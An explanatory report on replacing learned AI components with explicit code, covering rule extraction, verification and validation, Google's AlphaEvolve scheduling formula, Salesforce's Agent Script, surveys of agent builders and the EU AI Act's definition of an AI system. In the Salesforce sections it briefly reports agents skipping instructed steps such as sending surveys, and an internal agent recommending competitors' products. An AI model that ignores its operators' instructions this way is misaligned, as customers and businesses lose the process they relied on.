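# Replacing learned components of AI systems with explicit rules and code: why it is done and what it does to safety assurance

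## What it means to replace a learned component with code

Replacing a learned component with code means swapping a part of a software system that was trained on data for rules, formulas or conventional algorithms that a person can read step by step. A hospital might replace a neural network that predicts infections with a points table. A company might run a short program instead of sending every customer request to a language model. Engineers sometimes do the same with parts that search for an answer each time they run, such as route planners.

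Developers replace learned components with code for several reasons. Some want to keep a product outside the legal rules for AI, or to comply with those rules more easily. Others must explain decisions to customers, patients or auditors and want to take the explanation directly from the program. A team may expect code to do the job better, or may want cheaper or faster decisions. Engineers may also want reliability, because a deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input, and they hope it will be easier to test and repair. Security teams want to remove a model that an attacker could manipulate through text. A few researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) in *Provably Safe Systems*, want code because they hope to prove mathematically that it is safe.

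Learned components also replace code. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* described companies moving speech recognition, translation and other tasks from hand-written code to neural networks.

Readable code is easier to inspect than a trained network, almost by definition. A system that contains more of it is not necessarily safer, and distinguishing ease of inspection from safety requires some vocabulary.

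### From written rules to neural networks

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data. Developers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs match a large set of examples. Neural networks and language models are learned components. Safety engineers often call them "learning-enabled components", as in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023).

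A search-based component finds its answer at run time by exploring options. For example, a planner tries out sequences of actions, and an optimiser compares candidate solutions and keeps the best. The search procedure may be ordinary code, but a person can't tell from reading it what the answer will be. Explicit code, by contrast, consists of rules, formulas or conventional algorithms written so that a person can read and trace each step.

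Real systems mix all of these. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, analysed 2,928 open-source projects that use machine learning and found that ordinary source code still makes up most of them. So a replacement usually changes one part of a larger program, and a finding about the part does not automatically hold for the whole. (The law has its own definition of "AI system", which need not follow engineering usage.)

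Suppose a bank checks every outgoing payment, and one component outputs either "release" or "hold for review". That component could take several forms.

| Form | At the invented bank | What people decide | Can a person trace one decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Hold if the amount is above €5,000 and the payee is new | Every condition and threshold | Yes |
| Fitted points table | New payee 2 points, above €5,000 2 points, sent at night 1 point; hold at 4 or more | Which facts to offer; an algorithm sets the points | Yes, by adding up |
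| Learned decision tree | A chain of yes/no questions about the payment | Which facts to offer and how large the tree may grow; an algorithm picks the questions | Yes, while the tree is small |
| Neural network | Several hundred thousand weights that turn a payment into a score | The training data and the layout of the network | Not in practice |

The middle of this range is where people go wrong, because a learned model can look exactly like something a person wrote. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a list of three if-then rules that predicts from age, sex and earlier offences whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It reads like a rule of thumb. In fact an algorithm called CORELS fitted it to data from Florida, by looking for the rule list that minimises

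(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list, so at λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS was designed by experts rather than produced by a learning algorithm. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could read it well enough if its owner published it, but the owner keeps it as a trade secret. Anyone can read the list, even though a learning algorithm produced it, so whether people can read a model doesn't depend on where it came from. A model is interpretable if a person can read the model's own form.

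A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Suppose the bank keeps its neural network and adds a second program that prints a reason for each hold, such as "new payee". The bank has not replaced the network, which still makes the decisions, and the printed reason may have little to do with what the network computed. Rudin again uses COMPAS as an example. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the score with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that a formula can imitate a model's outputs while using quite different inputs, since race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. She adds that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell whether a given case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

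### Four routes to replacement

Developers get from a learned component to code by hand-writing, by extraction, by one-time generation or by partial replacement.

Writing the rules by hand is the oldest method. At the bank, fraud investigators write down what they know as rules, such as holding any payment above €5,000 to a payee the customer has not paid before, without using the old network. Experts have built "expert systems" this way since the 1970s. The method works only if people can put their knowledge into words. *Software 2.0* bases its case on this limit, arguing that for many real problems it is much easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write the program.

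Extraction starts from the trained network and derives a readable program that reproduces its behaviour. Researchers have worked on this since the late 1980s, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. With one of these, the bank would run its network on a million old payments, record each answer, and fit a decision tree to those answers. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual neurons or other parts of the network and then combine them.

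The usual measure of an extracted program is fidelity, which is how often it gives the same output as the network. If the bank's tree has 97% fidelity, it gives a different answer from the network on 30,000 of the million payments. That is a small inaccuracy if the tree is only used to explain the network. But if the tree replaces the network, 30,000 decisions change, and fidelity doesn't measure whether the new decisions are better.

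Rules with higher fidelity to the network tend to be harder to read. *ERIC* (2020), a method for extracting rules from image-recognition networks, attributes this trade-off to the information lost when continuous quantities are converted to discrete ones. Perfect agreement is still possible. The full rule list that *NN2Rules* (2022) derives always matches its network, and only the shortened list falls below 100%. But rules that match a network perfectly have the same accuracy as the network and make the same errors.

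Extraction also works on language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) record an agent at work, look for steps that gave identical output every time they recurred, and search for a small program that reproduces those steps.

In one-time generation, a language model writes the code and developers then take the model out of operation. An engineer at the bank gives a language model the written fraud policy, gets back a forty-line function, tests it and installs it. From then on, no model runs when a payment arrives. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) build systems of this kind for administrative work in health care, where the model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that developers have already tested. The attraction is that people can inspect, verify and reuse what the model wrote, a point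 the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) makes about programs that rewrite other programs. Unlike an extracted program, which has to match the old network's outputs, a generated program has to match an instruction, so the quality of the instruction becomes the weak point.

Replacement is often partial, meaning that only some of the job moves into code. Many payments carry a line of free text ("deposit for the flat, as agreed by phone") that rules handle badly. The bank could keep a language model just to sort such messages under four fixed labels, and let code combine the label with the amount and the payee. Trooskens and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a drug. A language model fills in four fields from the patient's chart. Code then approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if body-mass index is at least 30 and an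 earlier treatment failed, and otherwise denies it. Anyone can read the rule, but the facts it uses still come from a learned component, and Trooskens and colleagues concede that checks on the format of the model's output cannot detect a well-formed but false value.

Partial replacement can also split the work by input. Jaber and Jaber use their extracted program only for inputs that resemble recorded ones and pass the rest to the language model. When they set the test of resemblance too loosely, 48.9% of the program's answers were wrong, and no error was reported. That figure comes from the developers' own small benchmark and should not be treated as a general rate. The same kind of failure could occur at the bank if a new type of payment looked enough like an old type to get the old answer.

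A third arrangement keeps the learned component and puts code around it. The bank adds a runtime monitor to its network, code that checks a component as it runs and overrides it when a stated condition fails. The condition might be that no payment above €50,000 leaves without review, whatever the network's score. Sens and colleagues mention perception systems in self-driving cars that combine up to 28 learned models and rely on broadly similar hand-written safeguards.

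One-time generation can differ only slightly from partial replacement. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes programs for tasks on websites. Of 627 programs, 13 contained a path that calls a language model, and 11 took that path when they ran. The label "code without a model" therefore fits nearly all of the programs but is false for those 11.

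### Verification, validation and performance

A replacement's success depends on whether the code meets its specification, whether the specification is right, and whether the code does the job as well as the component it replaced.

A specification states what a component must do, precisely enough that the component can be checked against it. Verification means showing that the component meets the specification, and validation means showing that the specification is what the situation requires. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) repeats the traditional engineering questions, "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Under NASA's guidance to its engineers, verification tests check a product against its approved requirements in controlled conditions, while validation tests check it against the description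 of how people will use it, in realistic conditions and with typical users. The distinction applies to AI with little change. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the possibility that a system meets its formal requirements but still has unwanted consequences as a separate research problem.

In the bank example, suppose the specification is to hold every payment above €5,000 to a payee the customer has not paid before, and to release all others. An engineer writes this as a single condition. A colleague can verify it in a minute, and would notice if the code used "at least €5,000" instead of "above €5,000". Suppose the code is correct.

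Now suppose a thief gets into a customer's account and sends three payments of €4,000 each to a new payee. The code releases all three, as specified. The people who wrote the specification were thinking of single payments, but the situation called for a limit on the daily total. This is a failure of validation, and checking the code against the specification would never reveal it, because the two agree.

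Performance has to be measured. Suppose the bank runs both components on 100,000 old payments, 200 of them fraudulent. The network holds 1,000 payments and catches 160 of the frauds. The new code holds 3,000 and catches 110. The code catches 50 fewer frauds and delays 2,050 more legitimate payments, even though it is fully verified. Equal scores would not have shown that the specification was right either, because the bank only knows about the frauds that somebody discovered, and both components could miss the same kinds of undiscovered fraud.

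Readability helps most with verification. In *Compiled AI*, for example, the printed specification for the drug approval requires a body-mass index between 10 and 100, but the printed workflow code checks a blood-sugar value instead and has no such test for body-mass index. The missing check may be in the separate extraction step, but a reader comparing the two texts can quickly spot the discrepancy and know what to ask, which nobody could do with a table of weights.

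Being able to read a model's rules lets people argue about whether they are valid, but does not validate them. Rudin mentions the Burgess model, a points table from 1928 in which every line was legible. It raised a person's predicted chance of violating parole if he was a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well".

Trooskens and colleagues call their four checks on generated code (security, syntax, execution and accuracy) a validation pipeline, but these checks mostly compare the code with fixed rules and reference answers, so they belong largely to verification in the sense used above. The same paper lists the quality of the specification among its limitations and calls the problem fundamental. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to write both the code and the proof that it meets its specification, but they want people to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. That seems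 the right place to be careful, because a proof shows only that the code meets the specification, even if the specification is wrong.

A trained network often has no specification beyond its training examples. Hand-writing and one-time generation require someone to write a specification, which is a benefit but can also introduce new mistakes. Extraction avoids this work by using the network's outputs as the standard, so the resulting code inherits any errors in them.

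Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety or reliability. It has to cover both validation and verification, and the available evidence is uneven. Developers' accounts and surveys come first, because they record what people replaced and the reasons they gave. Legal texts come second and establish which duties a replacement removes and which remain. Controlled experiments come third and mainly measure performance. They first compare rules with learned models on the same task, then convert networks and searches into programs, and then replace language-model agents with generated code. Proofs come next and address only verification. Safety standards and designs in which code supervises a learned component follow. The accident and failure records of systems built on explicit rules come last, and these systems have been in use long enough for wrong specifications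 to cause harm.

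## What developers report: deployed systems and surveys

Google and Salesforce have publicly explained why they used explicit code for jobs that a learned component could have done. Google uses a short scoring formula inside its data centres, and Salesforce uses a scripting language for the agents it sells to other businesses. Surveys help show whether other teams reason the same way, though they cover only people who agree to answer.

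### A scoring formula at Google

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines in the company's data centres. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A poor assignment can leave a machine with spare processors but no free memory, so it can't accept another job. Engineers call the leftover capacity "stranded". *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), reports a new formula that strands less of it.

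The tool that found the formula is also called AlphaEvolve. People supply a starting program and a function that scores candidate programs automatically. The tool picks a program from its database, prompts a language model to edit it, runs the edited version, scores it and stores the result. High-scoring programs then become starting points for further edits. For Borg, the search began with the formula already in use, and the scores came from a simulator built on snapshots of past workloads. The winning formula also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google installed it on all its machines. No language model runs when Borg places a job, so this is one-time generation.

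The formula fits in a seven-line function. Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, alongside its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it (the numbers are invented).

| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
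|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| B | 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 2 CPUs, no memory |
| C | 20 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 CPUs, 72 GB |

Machine B, where the job would strand two CPUs, comes last because of the terms m/c and c/m. These add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of CPU and memory, and to more than 2 when the shares differ. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, so C beats A.

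Anyone who can read the function can also find things to question. The code calls c and m "residuals", but a residual is normally what remains, while c and m are the shares the job would use up. A job that requested no memory would make the formula divide by zero, so someone needs to know whether Borg ever receives such a job.

Measurements after the rollout showed an average gain of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that the formula had by then been in production for over a year.

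The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to earn a high score. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred the code because it performed better and because engineers could interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it more easily. They consider those qualities essential in a system this critical. They give no figures comparing the code with reinforcement learning, and the 0.7% seems to be the gain over the old formula, so readers have only the developers' word that the code performed better than the network. The practical reasons are easier to believe, since a reader can see most of those qualities in the printed function.

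The Borg case also didn't involve removing a learned component, because Google replaced an older formula with a new one and decided against installing a learned component. The case is good evidence about why engineers prefer code, but it doesn't show what happens when they take out a working model.

Borg first works out which machines can run a job, and the formula only ranks those. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". A bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. A neural network in the same position would have had the same protection, because the protection comes from the design around the formula, not from its readability. Readability instead helps people find out why a particular job landed on a particular machine.

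The white paper's second case replaces search with code. Training a large model involves multiplying very large matrices, and the hardware does this faster if a program first cuts them into tiles of a suitable size. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers can run a search that tries many sizes, or they can write a rule that picks one. According to Novikov and colleagues, the search interrupts researchers' work and must be rerun whenever the shapes change, while a good rule covers every shape. Such rules are hard to write by hand, so the team used AlphaEvolve to find one.

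They collected real matrix shapes from users, gave half to the tool and kept the other half for testing. The resulting rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%. Again, the published comparison is with older code, and Novikov and colleagues don't report how the rule compares with the search it would replace. A wrong tile size slows the operation but doesn't change the product of the matrices, so trying new code here is also low-risk.

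Developers' accounts can be loose with numbers. The white paper says AlphaEvolve saved "several months" of engineering effort on this task, while the announcement from the same week says it saved weeks. The difference matters little, but both texts come from the same team, and outsiders can't check either figure.

### Salesforce takes decisions back from the language model

Google never put a learned component in charge of ranking machines. Salesforce, by contrast, first let language models make every decision in Agentforce, a product companies use to build agents that answer customers, qualify job candidates or move a request through several internal systems. A model interpreted each message, chose the next action and wrote the reply. Salesforce later stopped using models for some of these decisions.

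Salesforce's guide for software architects describes what went wrong with that design. Identical requests could take different routes, so a workflow that passed its tests might behave differently in production, and engineers had no reliable way to reproduce a fault. Even a simple conversation required at least three calls to a language model, and longer tasks needed five or more. Agents forgot information from earlier steps and sent customers back to steps they had already finished. Audits were also a problem, because a company in a regulated industry may have to show that it followed a set process for a given transaction, and the guide warns that a compliance review will not accept "the agent decided" as a defence.

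These complaints became news in December 2025, when The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The most widely repeated remark was from Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes her as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", while Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* gives the wording as "more trust in the LLM a year ago". The Decoder reports that she blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

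Two examples of ignored instructions circulated with the story. Vivint, a home security company, told its agent to send customers a satisfaction survey, but the agent sometimes didn't. Salesforce customers also noticed that models began to leave out steps when given more than eight instructions. Keenan's *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, an essay that defends Salesforce, includes both examples. Cygnus Alpha, a blog with a second-hand account of the story, attributes the figure of eight to Salesforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad. The figure is best treated as an anecdote about particular models at a particular time. The general pattern has firmer support. In TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce head discusses future of AI agents*, Madhav Thattai, who runs Agentforce, says on the record that language models make mistakes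 more easily as their instructions get more complicated, and that some of his customers work in industries where staff follow the process 99.9% of the time.

Salesforce objected to how journalists told this story. Thattai told Morgan that the company had not lost trust in language models but wanted more control over how agents work. He added that the company had held from the start that a language model alone is not sufficient. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) calls the added determinism a step forward for AI. Keenan goes further, accusing the press of judging business software as if it were a chatbot and saying that the language model was always going to be one component among many.

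Salesforce had already presented Agent Script, its new language for controlling agents, at its October conference, where an executive promised "more determinism and more control", according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*. This timing supports the company a little, because it shows that the change was not a sudden retreat in December. But Parulekar was comparing December with the year before, so an October launch is equally consistent with her account. The two sides mostly agree about what happened and disagree about whether to call the response a loss of confidence. Thattai himself told Morgan that models reason less consistently as workflows become more complex, and that 90% consistency is "not okay" in finance or health care.

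### How Agent Script divides the work

Agent Script lets a developer write two kinds of instruction in the same file. Logic instructions run as code without a language model. Prompt instructions are ordinary sentences that a language model interprets when the agent runs. A compiler turns the file into a graph of steps, and a program follows the graph and calls the model only at prompt instructions. Salesforce advises developers to write a decision as logic whenever they can express it as code, and to reserve the model for judgement, interpretation and conversation.

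The guide's main example is a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has named a source account and a destination account, and that the amount is above zero and within a limit. The code sets the variable "validation_passed" to true only if every check succeeds. Until then, the transfer is not among the actions the model can choose, so the model cannot start one, whatever the customer types. If the amount exceeds the limit, the model explains the options, such as sending less or splitting the payment. The guide warns developers never to let the model set the variable itself, because the safeguard would then depend on the model it is supposed to restrain.

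(An agent that suggests splitting to anyone who hits the limit invites the thief's trick from the earlier bank example, unless another rule caps the total.)

This improves on writing "always check the limit first" in a prompt, which the model may or may not follow. It also introduces new failures, several of which Salesforce documents. Its guide recommends enforcing business rules with code in a block that runs after the model has finished. But if an action has a certain display setting, the platform leaves the loop as soon as the model chooses to show the action's output, and the block never runs. The model's choice can therefore prevent a coded rule from being enforced. Salesforce calls this known behaviour and tells developers to move critical logic elsewhere.

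Another block runs before the model sees anything and again after every tool call, so code there that writes a record or contacts an outside service may do so several times in one exchange. An action also stays available after the agent has used it unless the developer blocks it, so the model may call it repeatedly. In the bank example, the agent could send the same transfer twice. These are all ordinary programming mistakes, and a careful reader of the script has some chance of finding them. But that reader also needs to know the platform's rules, because the script doesn't show that a display setting can switch off a later check.

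Some Agentforce customers must show a particular form or legal notice at a particular moment, such as a suitability disclosure with every investment recommendation. A language model used to choose what appeared on the screen. In *How Agentforce Achieves 100% Deterministic Rendering for AI Agent UX*, Abhi Rathna, a product director at the company, gives the hypothetical example of a model that is told to show a disclosure, does so in 99 conversations and skips it in the hundredth. The team therefore moved only this decision into code. A developer now ties a form to an action, and code displays the form whenever the action runs. The system also logs each display, so a compliance officer can show an auditor when it happened.

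Rathna calls this a 100% guarantee, which is fair once the recommendation action has run. But the language model still decides which actions to run. If it gave investment advice in plain conversation without triggering the recommendation action, the rule tying the disclosure to that action would not apply. The drug-approval system in *Compiled AI* has the same gap.

Salesforce's guide lists eight points at which the platform still calls a model, including sorting incoming requests and choosing the next action. Agent Script is a fairly modest case of partial replacement.

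Salesforce's admissions that its agents skip steps deserve more trust than its promises that added control will fix them, because the admissions don't help its marketing and the promises do. Agentforce brings in about $1.2 billion a year, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, but many buyers have been slow to use it. LeMagIT's *Salesforce renforce le déterminisme et la gouvernance de ses agents IA* (2026) counts some 23,000 customers in February 2026, of whom just over 4,000 had an agent in production, according to executives. Salesforce therefore has a strong incentive to tell hesitant customers that its agents lacked control and that it now sells a product that provides it.

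### A rule that Salesforce loosened again

Salesforce has also described a rule that made its own agent worse. *The “Intern” in the Machine* reports that an internal service agent, broadly instructed to be helpful, began recommending competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. The team responded with a strict rule against mentioning any other company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned, because it couldn't name that software. The team replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

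The strict rule failed at validation. The new instruction may well suit the situation better, but nobody can verify it in the same way. A program can check whether a reply contains a competitor's name, but it can't easily check whether the reply served the customer's best interest. Salesforce reports that the new instruction worked but gives no figures for it or for the strict rule.

Salesforce expects more loosening of this kind. The article compares today's agents with interns, who start with a script and earn more freedom as they prove reliable. If that is right, companies will remove some of the code they are now adding when models improve. There was little sign of this by August 2026. Arundhati Bhattacharya, who heads Salesforce's South Asian business, said in an interview that the company's library of guardrails for agents was growing larger than its library of permissions (Shinde,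 2026, *SaaSpocalypse probably premature*).

Google, too, has worked on both explicit code and learned components. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year after the first announcement, reports more conventional code from the same tool, including a rule for the Spanner database that reduced surplus writes to storage by 20%. It also reports better neural networks. In one project on electricity grids, the tool raised the share of problems for which a trained network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a large model. The engineers who praised readable code for Borg chose it for a small decision that a few lines could express and a simulator could score, and were evidently not trying to get rid of learned components in general.

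### Why teams keep their agents simple

Two large companies may not be typical. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams in depth. The survey drew 306 responses, and the main results cover the 86 that concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so individual questions often have fewer than 86 answers.

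Pan and colleagues report that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixty people answered that question. Even with a random sample of that size, the 68% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited through a summit on agents, a meetup, an online course at Berkeley and professional networks, and found interview subjects by starting from their own contacts at large technology companies. They warn readers against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The interviews are more useful here because they record the interviewees' reasons.

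Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows in which people had fixed the order of tasks beforehand. One team builds an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A language model carries out each step but does not choose which step comes next. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

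The teams said they wanted control and wanted experts to be able to review the agent's work. They limited the number of steps because problems were complex, models plan unpredictably, and each step takes time. Shorter runs also leave less room for errors to accumulate. If a hypothetical agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes five steps correctly 77% of the time and ten steps 60% of the time. A person who checks the work after step five can catch an early mistake before it affects later steps.

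New model versions were another reason for caution. Teams had tuned their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model could break a working agent even if it was more capable overall. One team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones. Fixed code has the advantage that it doesn't change when a supplier updates its model, but Google and Salesforce give little emphasis to this in their public reasons. The Salesforce guide mentions model versions once, as a source of inconsistent behaviour.

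The interviewed teams mostly regarded running costs as negligible beside the salaries of the nurses and engineers whose time the agents saved. Salesforce, however, complains about paying for several model calls in every conversation. A model call costs much more than running a line of code but much less than an hour of a specialist's time, so the strength of the cost argument depends on whether the agent is used in place of code or a specialist. Few of the teams minded slowness either, as two thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

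Legal duties and explanation also ranked low among developers' difficulties. When 29 respondents ranked their biggest challenges, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance came first for one person (3%). These answers don't necessarily conflict with Salesforce's emphasis on auditors, even though finance and banking was among the most common fields in the survey, because respondents were ranking difficulties rather than motives. A bank may find compliance easy because it already uses a fixed workflow with human approval. Pan and colleagues add that over half of the deployed agents serve a company's own employees, where mistakes have milder consequences, so the answers might change as more agents deal with the public.

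Some of the findings favour the learned component. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as ordinary software or human work, but 83% of those preferred the agent. This is weaker evidence for agents than it seems, because a team that tried an agent, found that ordinary software did the job better and switched would no longer have a deployed agent to report on.

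The way teams check results is a stronger argument against code. People review the output in 74% of the surveyed systems, and automatic rules check it in 42%. The interviews suggest that this is because customer support and personnel questions need judgement that rules about the form of an answer cannot capture. Teams that want to write rules that capture this judgement apparently can't, at least for the part of the job where the agent is most useful. So they use code for the order of the steps, for permissions and for limits on what the agent may touch. One team gives its agent read-only access, so that it can write a report about a fault but cannot change the system where the fault occurred.

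It remains unclear whether the simple designs are more reliable. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions side by side. Their preference for fixed workflows deserves some weight because it reflects engineering experience, but few of them could quantify the benefit. Controlled comparisons, discussed later in this report, are better suited to measuring it.

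### What the finance survey can and can't tell

Banks and insurers must often justify their decisions, so they are a natural place to look for teams that gave up an opaque model. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran the survey in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the third in a series. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75% of the 118 firms surveyed already used AI, and that nearly half of those users had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used.

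That may partly reflect firms' reliance on outside suppliers rather than pent-up demand for interpretable models. Another law firm, Linklaters, points out that firms were buying many more of their systems from outside suppliers than in 2022, and that this affects how well they understand them. A bank may not understand its system because it uses a neural network, or because a supplier won't disclose how the product works, as with COMPAS. Replacing the network with a points table helps only in the first case. A bank that rents its model may also lack the access it needs to replace part of it with code.

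### The replacements that nobody reports

Measuring how often teams remove learned components would require following systems over time. Pan and colleagues surveyed agents that were in use, so a team that had replaced its agent with a script would not have been among the 86. Researchers could search the version histories of the open-source projects that Sens and colleagues analysed for changes that replace a model call with new conditions. They would still need to read the developers' notes to tell a deliberate replacement from an abandoned feature, and they could not study private systems like Borg this way.

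Without such a count, readers depend on what developers choose to publish, which is a biased sample. Suppose 100 teams replace a model with code and 30 are happy with the result. If half of the happy teams write about it but only one in ten of the others do, the public record will contain 15 successes and 7 failures. Replacement will seem to work about two-thirds of the time, although only 30% of the teams were happy with it.

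## What the law says: the scope of AI rules and duties to explain

Laws are public, so legal evidence doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish. It shows what a developer could gain by replacing a model with code, but not whether any developer has done so for that reason. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, which a developer might hope to avoid by removing the AI. Laws on data protection, credit and medical devices require firms to explain particular decisions or recommendations, and a developer might expect readable code to make that easier.

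### How the AI Act defines an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Most of this definition also fits ordinary software. A payroll program runs on a machine, works without anyone's help and produces outputs. It doesn't adapt, but the definition doesn't require that. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers" how to generate its outputs.

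Recital 12, which explains the Act's definition of an AI system, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also lists machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, as the techniques that make inference possible. An expert system uses such an approach, but people write its rules, so it seems to be both included and excluded. The legal blog Data Protection Report points out this contradiction.

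Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, try to resolve whether rule-based software counts as AI by stressing the word "how" in the Act's definition, under which an AI system infers "how to generate outputs". They imagine software that decides asylum claims. On their reading, if the software learned its method from past cases, it inferred how to decide and is an AI system. If it applies rules that people wrote, it infers only the decision, and the Act doesn't cover it. They compare the rule-based version to a compiler, which can be very complicated and still isn't AI. A logic-based program that first worked out its own method of deciding claims would be covered, but the logicians they consulted doubted that such a program could exist.

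On this reading, the Act does not cover hand-written rules, however complex or potentially harmful they are. Hermanns and colleagues acknowledge that some legal scholars object. One of them, Krönke, argues that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as learned ones. The objection has force because the Act would not cover a program with ten thousand hand-written rules that nobody can follow, but it would cover Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests, since an algorithm fitted that list to data.

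### The Commission's guidelines

The Act requires the European Commission to explain the definition of an AI system. The final version of its explanation, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed official statement of which systems the definition covers.

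| Paragraph | What it covers | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Expert systems, and search and optimisation methods | AI techniques |
| 42 | Systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods" | Outside the definition |
| 46 | Fixed rules programmed by people, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life | Outside |
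| 48 | Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that uses minimax | Outside |
| 49 | Systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can achieve, such as always predicting the average | Outside |
| 63 | The vast majority of AI systems | Inside the definition, but with no duties under the Act |

Paragraphs 39 and 48 are hard to reconcile. The chess program uses minimax, a search method that considers each possible move, works out the opponent's best reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Paragraph 39 counts searching among the operations of AI systems, but paragraph 48 leaves the program out because it needs no prior learning from data. A developer who replaces a search-based route planner with fixed rules therefore can't be sure that the planner was ever an AI system.

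The guidelines treat medical expert systems similarly. Paragraph 39 gives early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, and paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", but the guidelines give no way to tell the two apart. Data Protection Report concludes that the guidelines seem to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, whoever wrote them. Hermanns and colleagues had read the Act in almost the opposite way a year earlier.

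The sharpest dispute concerns logistic regression, a method that multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Many lenders and insurers use it. On a quick reading, paragraph 42 seems to exclude their models from the Act, and Data Protection Report expected this exclusion to matter a great deal to the industry.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only when it is used to improve an optimisation method. Paragraph 45 supports this, because it contrasts adjustments that make a system compute faster with adjustments to its "decision making models". In the ICCL's example, a regression used to decide who gets a public benefit adjusts a decision-making model, so the Act applies. The ICCL also argues that the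 Commission's reasoning conflicts with the Act. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing, yet the Commission writes that these models can infer and still don't go beyond it. Paragraph 42 treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. The ICCL calls this reasoning bizarre, and it is hard to see why a model's age should determine what kind of model it is.

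The ICCL was criticising the February 2025 version, but the Commission kept the disputed wording in July. Its reading of paragraph 42 fits the surrounding paragraphs better than the lenders' does. Still, the sentence is so badly drafted that a lender could defend the other reading in good faith.

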